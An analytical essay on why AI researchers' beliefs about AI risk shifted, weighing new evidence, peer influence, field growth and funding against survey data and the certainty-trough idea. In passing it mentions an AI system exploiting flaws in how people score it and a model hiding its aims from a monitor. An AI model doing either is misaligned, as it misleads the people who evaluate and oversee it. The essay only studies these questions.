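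This study suggests that safety and ethics researchers, who are well placed to find flaws in one another's assumptions, work together less often than they could. It doesn't measure consensus, because people can agree without writing a paper together.

### Four explanations of the shift

Opinion could have moved for at least four reasons, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
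|---|---|
| New evidence | Experienced researchers change their minds soon after surprising systems appear |
| Respected colleagues | Public warnings multiply after famous people speak, while anonymous answers change less |
| New members | Newcomers differ from veterans, and individuals' answers stay much the same |
| Employers and funders | Views differ between companies and universities, or follow the money |

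New evidence best explains the change in when experts expected human-level AI. Hinton and Bengio had worked in the field for decades, and both said that recent systems had made them expect it sooner. The dates forecast in AI Impacts' surveys also became much earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the field's membership can't have changed enough in one year to explain that.

Support for safety research rose mostly before ChatGPT, but new evidence could still have caused the rise, because researchers had already seen GPT-3 and other large language models. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. It found that 57% already thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI.

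The typical estimate of the risk stayed the same, so new evidence explains less about it. A more capable model is direct evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control it.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Respected colleagues can change what people say without changing what they believe. Suppose 36 of the 100 researchers at a conference think an AI catastrophe is plausible, but each assumes that hardly anyone else does. None of them mentions it in a talk or a grant application, for fear of looking foolish, and everyone takes the silence as proof that nobody is worried. Then several famous colleagues sign a public statement about the risk. The 36 now know they aren't alone, though they have learned nothing new about AI. Several speak up, and the field seems to have suddenly changed its mind.

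The Center for AI Safety hoped its 2023 extinction statement would work in roughly this way. Michael and colleagues had tested part of the idea a year earlier by asking language researchers both what they believed and what share of their colleagues would agree. They analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. The average predictions come from the version that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published the following year:

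| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
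| The field should make more use of insights from related disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Future research in the field will do more good than harm | 87% | 71% |

Language researchers' average prediction of their colleagues' views on AI catastrophe was almost exactly right, but they were much worse at judging their colleagues' faith in scaling. A researcher who doubted that bigger models would solve everything could easily have felt outnumbered, even though 83% of the field shared that doubt.

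This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that worried researchers kept quiet because they underestimated how many others were worried. An accurate average can hide large individual errors. If half the respondents had predicted 10% and half 64%, the average would still have been 37%, but half would have thought concern very rare. Individual predictions across the survey were typically wrong by about 20 percentage points. People who don't know the answer also tend to guess near the middle of the scale, so the average may have been close to the truth by chance.

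Researchers may also stay silent even if they know what their colleagues think. Someone who correctly guesses that a third of the field shares her concern may still expect most reviewers of her next paper not to share it. Michael and colleagues mention a similar danger, that early-career researchers will avoid a topic they think important if they believe the community doesn't value it. In that case, a statement signed by famous people would help by making the subject respectable, not by correcting estimates of how common the concern is.

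People outside the field may have misjudged its views more than people inside it did. One reader commented on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the survey team, that they had expected fewer language researchers to take AGI seriously or to think it could be catastrophic.

More than 36% of respondents may have been seriously concerned, since some said they would have agreed if the question had mentioned something less extreme than nuclear war. Others were thinking of accidents, such as a system that launches weapons because it meets conditions unlike those in its training. Such an accident would be a catastrophe caused by AI, but not necessarily by a system with aims of its own.

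The record from 2023 onward also suggests that famous, respected colleagues influenced what researchers said in public more than what they privately believed. The number of researchers signing warnings rose suddenly, but AI Impacts' anonymous survey in October 2023 found no rise in the estimated risk and hardly any in support for safety research.

### How a field can change when nobody in it does

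Suppose that in 2015 a field has 1,000 researchers, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4% on average. Over the next ten years 200 of them leave, and the 800 who stay still average 4%. Meanwhile 3,200 people join, with an average of 9%. The new average is

(800 × 4% + 3,200 × 9%) ÷ 4,000 = 8%.

A field's average estimate of AI risk can double without any member changing their mind, if newcomers are more worried than veterans. Suppose the veterans' average estimate is 4%, and the field grows fivefold as newcomers who average 9% join. The field's average rises to 8%. If the veterans then halved their estimates, it would still be 7.6%. These numbers are invented, but the growth is realistic, since the number of authors at the two conferences AI Impacts originally surveyed grew even faster.

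Many of today's researchers weren't in the field when the sceptics wrote. About half of the language researchers in Michael and colleagues' survey first published in the field in 2015 or later. Newcomers could easily have adopted different views, because by then they could study safety and publish on it. But the published results don't show how far newcomers' views of AI risk differ from veterans'.

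Changes in the field's gender balance probably explain little of the shift in views. In the survey, 46% of women thought an AI catastrophe plausible, a higher share than among respondents overall. A quarter of respondents were women. If the same is true of the field, raising women's share to 35% would raise the overall figure by only a little more than one percentage point.

New members of the field are a plausible cause of the slow rise in support for safety research from 2016 to 2022, but not of the sudden change in forecast dates afterwards. Researchers could distinguish new members' influence from existing members changing their minds if they reported survey results by year of entry into the field and surveyed the same people again.

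### Employers, funders and the growth of AI safety

Self-interest is the hardest of the four explanations to test because it can account for opposite claims. A company might play down the risks to avoid regulation, or exaggerate them to make its product seem powerful.

A better test is to compare people with different employers. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Employment is clearly related to views of employers, but the evidence that it is related to views of risk is weaker. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also slightly more likely to name jobs as their greatest worry (9% against 7%) and more likely to name hype (7% against 4%), even though companies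 profit from hype.

Industry and academic researchers differed little on some questions where money was directly at stake. Among industry researchers, 43% said AI companies should train models only on material whose creators had explicitly permitted it, compared with 47% of academics. This gap should have been wider if employers strongly controlled their staff's opinions. The comparison can't rule out subtler effects, since people may choose employers whose views they already share.

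Funders have probably had more influence on which questions researchers study. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophical work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credit effective altruism with heavy influence on the field's direction. They regard *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Dubhashi and Lappin had praised, as the step that turned philosophical worries into a technical programme. It set out five problems:

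- avoiding harmful side effects
- stopping a system from exploiting flaws in how people score it
- supervising work that people find hard to check
- letting a system explore without doing damage
- coping with conditions unlike those in training

A student could work on any of these without believing that AI might cause extinction, and a reviewer could judge the result by ordinary scientific standards. That made it much easier for a minority concern to enter mainstream conferences. Grants also helped, beginning with those Musk funded in 2015. People who already feared superintelligence also gained places in established bodies. For example, Bourgon and Mallah chaired IEEE's committee on the subject.

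By 2020–2025, AI safety had become a substantial field. Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 of the papers they studied as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics. But the safety papers made up less than 3% of everything the twelve conferences published, so most AI researchers were still working on something else.

The size of a field is poor evidence for the beliefs that started it. Funders can pay for research on a danger that turns out to be small, and the researchers they pay have a reason to think the danger matters. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues for the criticism that this community puts speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate and unequally distributed ones. But research on a danger needs money, and companies had little reason to provide it in 2015, so the field got started with outside funding,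 which doesn't show whether its results are correct.

### Are the people closest to AI less certain about it?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argued that the people who build a technology can trust it less than the people who rely on it. In his study of nuclear missile guidance, the engineers who produced the knowledge about a missile's accuracy knew its weaknesses and had doubts. People one step removed, who relied on the missile but hadn't done that work, were more confident. The greatest doubts came from people hostile to the whole technology, such as those who wanted the United States to rely on bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident group in the middle forms a trough.

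O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support this idea for AI, because there is "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". Their survey shows that researchers have many different worries, but each researcher could still be sure of their own view. On the question about training data, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public. This is only one policy question, but it gives no sign that researchers are less sure than outsiders.

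People who worked on leading systems provide better evidence. Horvitz, who studied GPT-4 before its release, wrote that scientists had a poor understanding of what such models can do. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 wanted the means to slow automated AI development. Both fit MacKenzie's picture of insiders with doubts. But in the UCL survey, researchers at firms thought the public was too worried more often than academics did, and many of these researchers are presumably closer to commercial systems than academics are.

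Doubt can also either lower or raise concern about AI, and a single scale of certainty can't distinguish between the two. An engineer who doubts that a model works well may think it too weak to be dangerous, while one who doubts that its safeguards work has a reason to worry more.

Myanna Lahsen found further problems with the certainty trough when she interviewed and observed climate modellers. Producers of the models were hard to separate from users, and were sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's shortcomings. Both problems are probably greater in AI. One company may train a model, another build a product with it and a third test it. Developers also don't write the rules a large neural network uses to reach its answers, so working closely with it gives them less insight than a missile engineer has into a missile.

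AI therefore fits the certainty trough only loosely so far. To test the fit properly, researchers would have to ask three groups how confident they are in the same specific claims: people who train leading models, people who build products with them, and managers who buy those products.

### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

Nobody can get better at predicting human extinction the way weather forecasters improve, by finding out the next day whether they were right. Several groups can also claim relevant expertise, and they disagree.

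The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

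It isn't obvious which group to trust. The specialists know more about how a disaster might happen, but people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. The superforecasters have shown they can avoid common errors, but only on questions settled within a few years. That skill may not carry over to a technology without precedent.

The choice of experts within computer science also affects how worried experts appear. Among language researchers who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority, 53% thought an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% overall. This contrasts with the criticism, sometimes made, that existential risk is a preoccupation of privileged researchers. Michael and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect the harm technology already does to underrepresented groups. A panel that left these researchers out might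 seem less worried.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their objection is reasonable for a question such as whether humanity will survive the century, which depends on politics and war as well as software, but less reasonable for narrower questions. Machine-learning researchers can test whether a model hides its aims from a monitor. Security engineers know how easily an intruder could copy a model, and people who study governments know how slowly officials respond to warnings.

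It would be more useful to ask each group about the part it understands, and to publish the reasons with the numbers. Others could then see whether two experts disagree about the technology or about how people would respond to it. This would also help with Miller's first condition, because experts who have to defend each step must agree on what would count as evidence for it.
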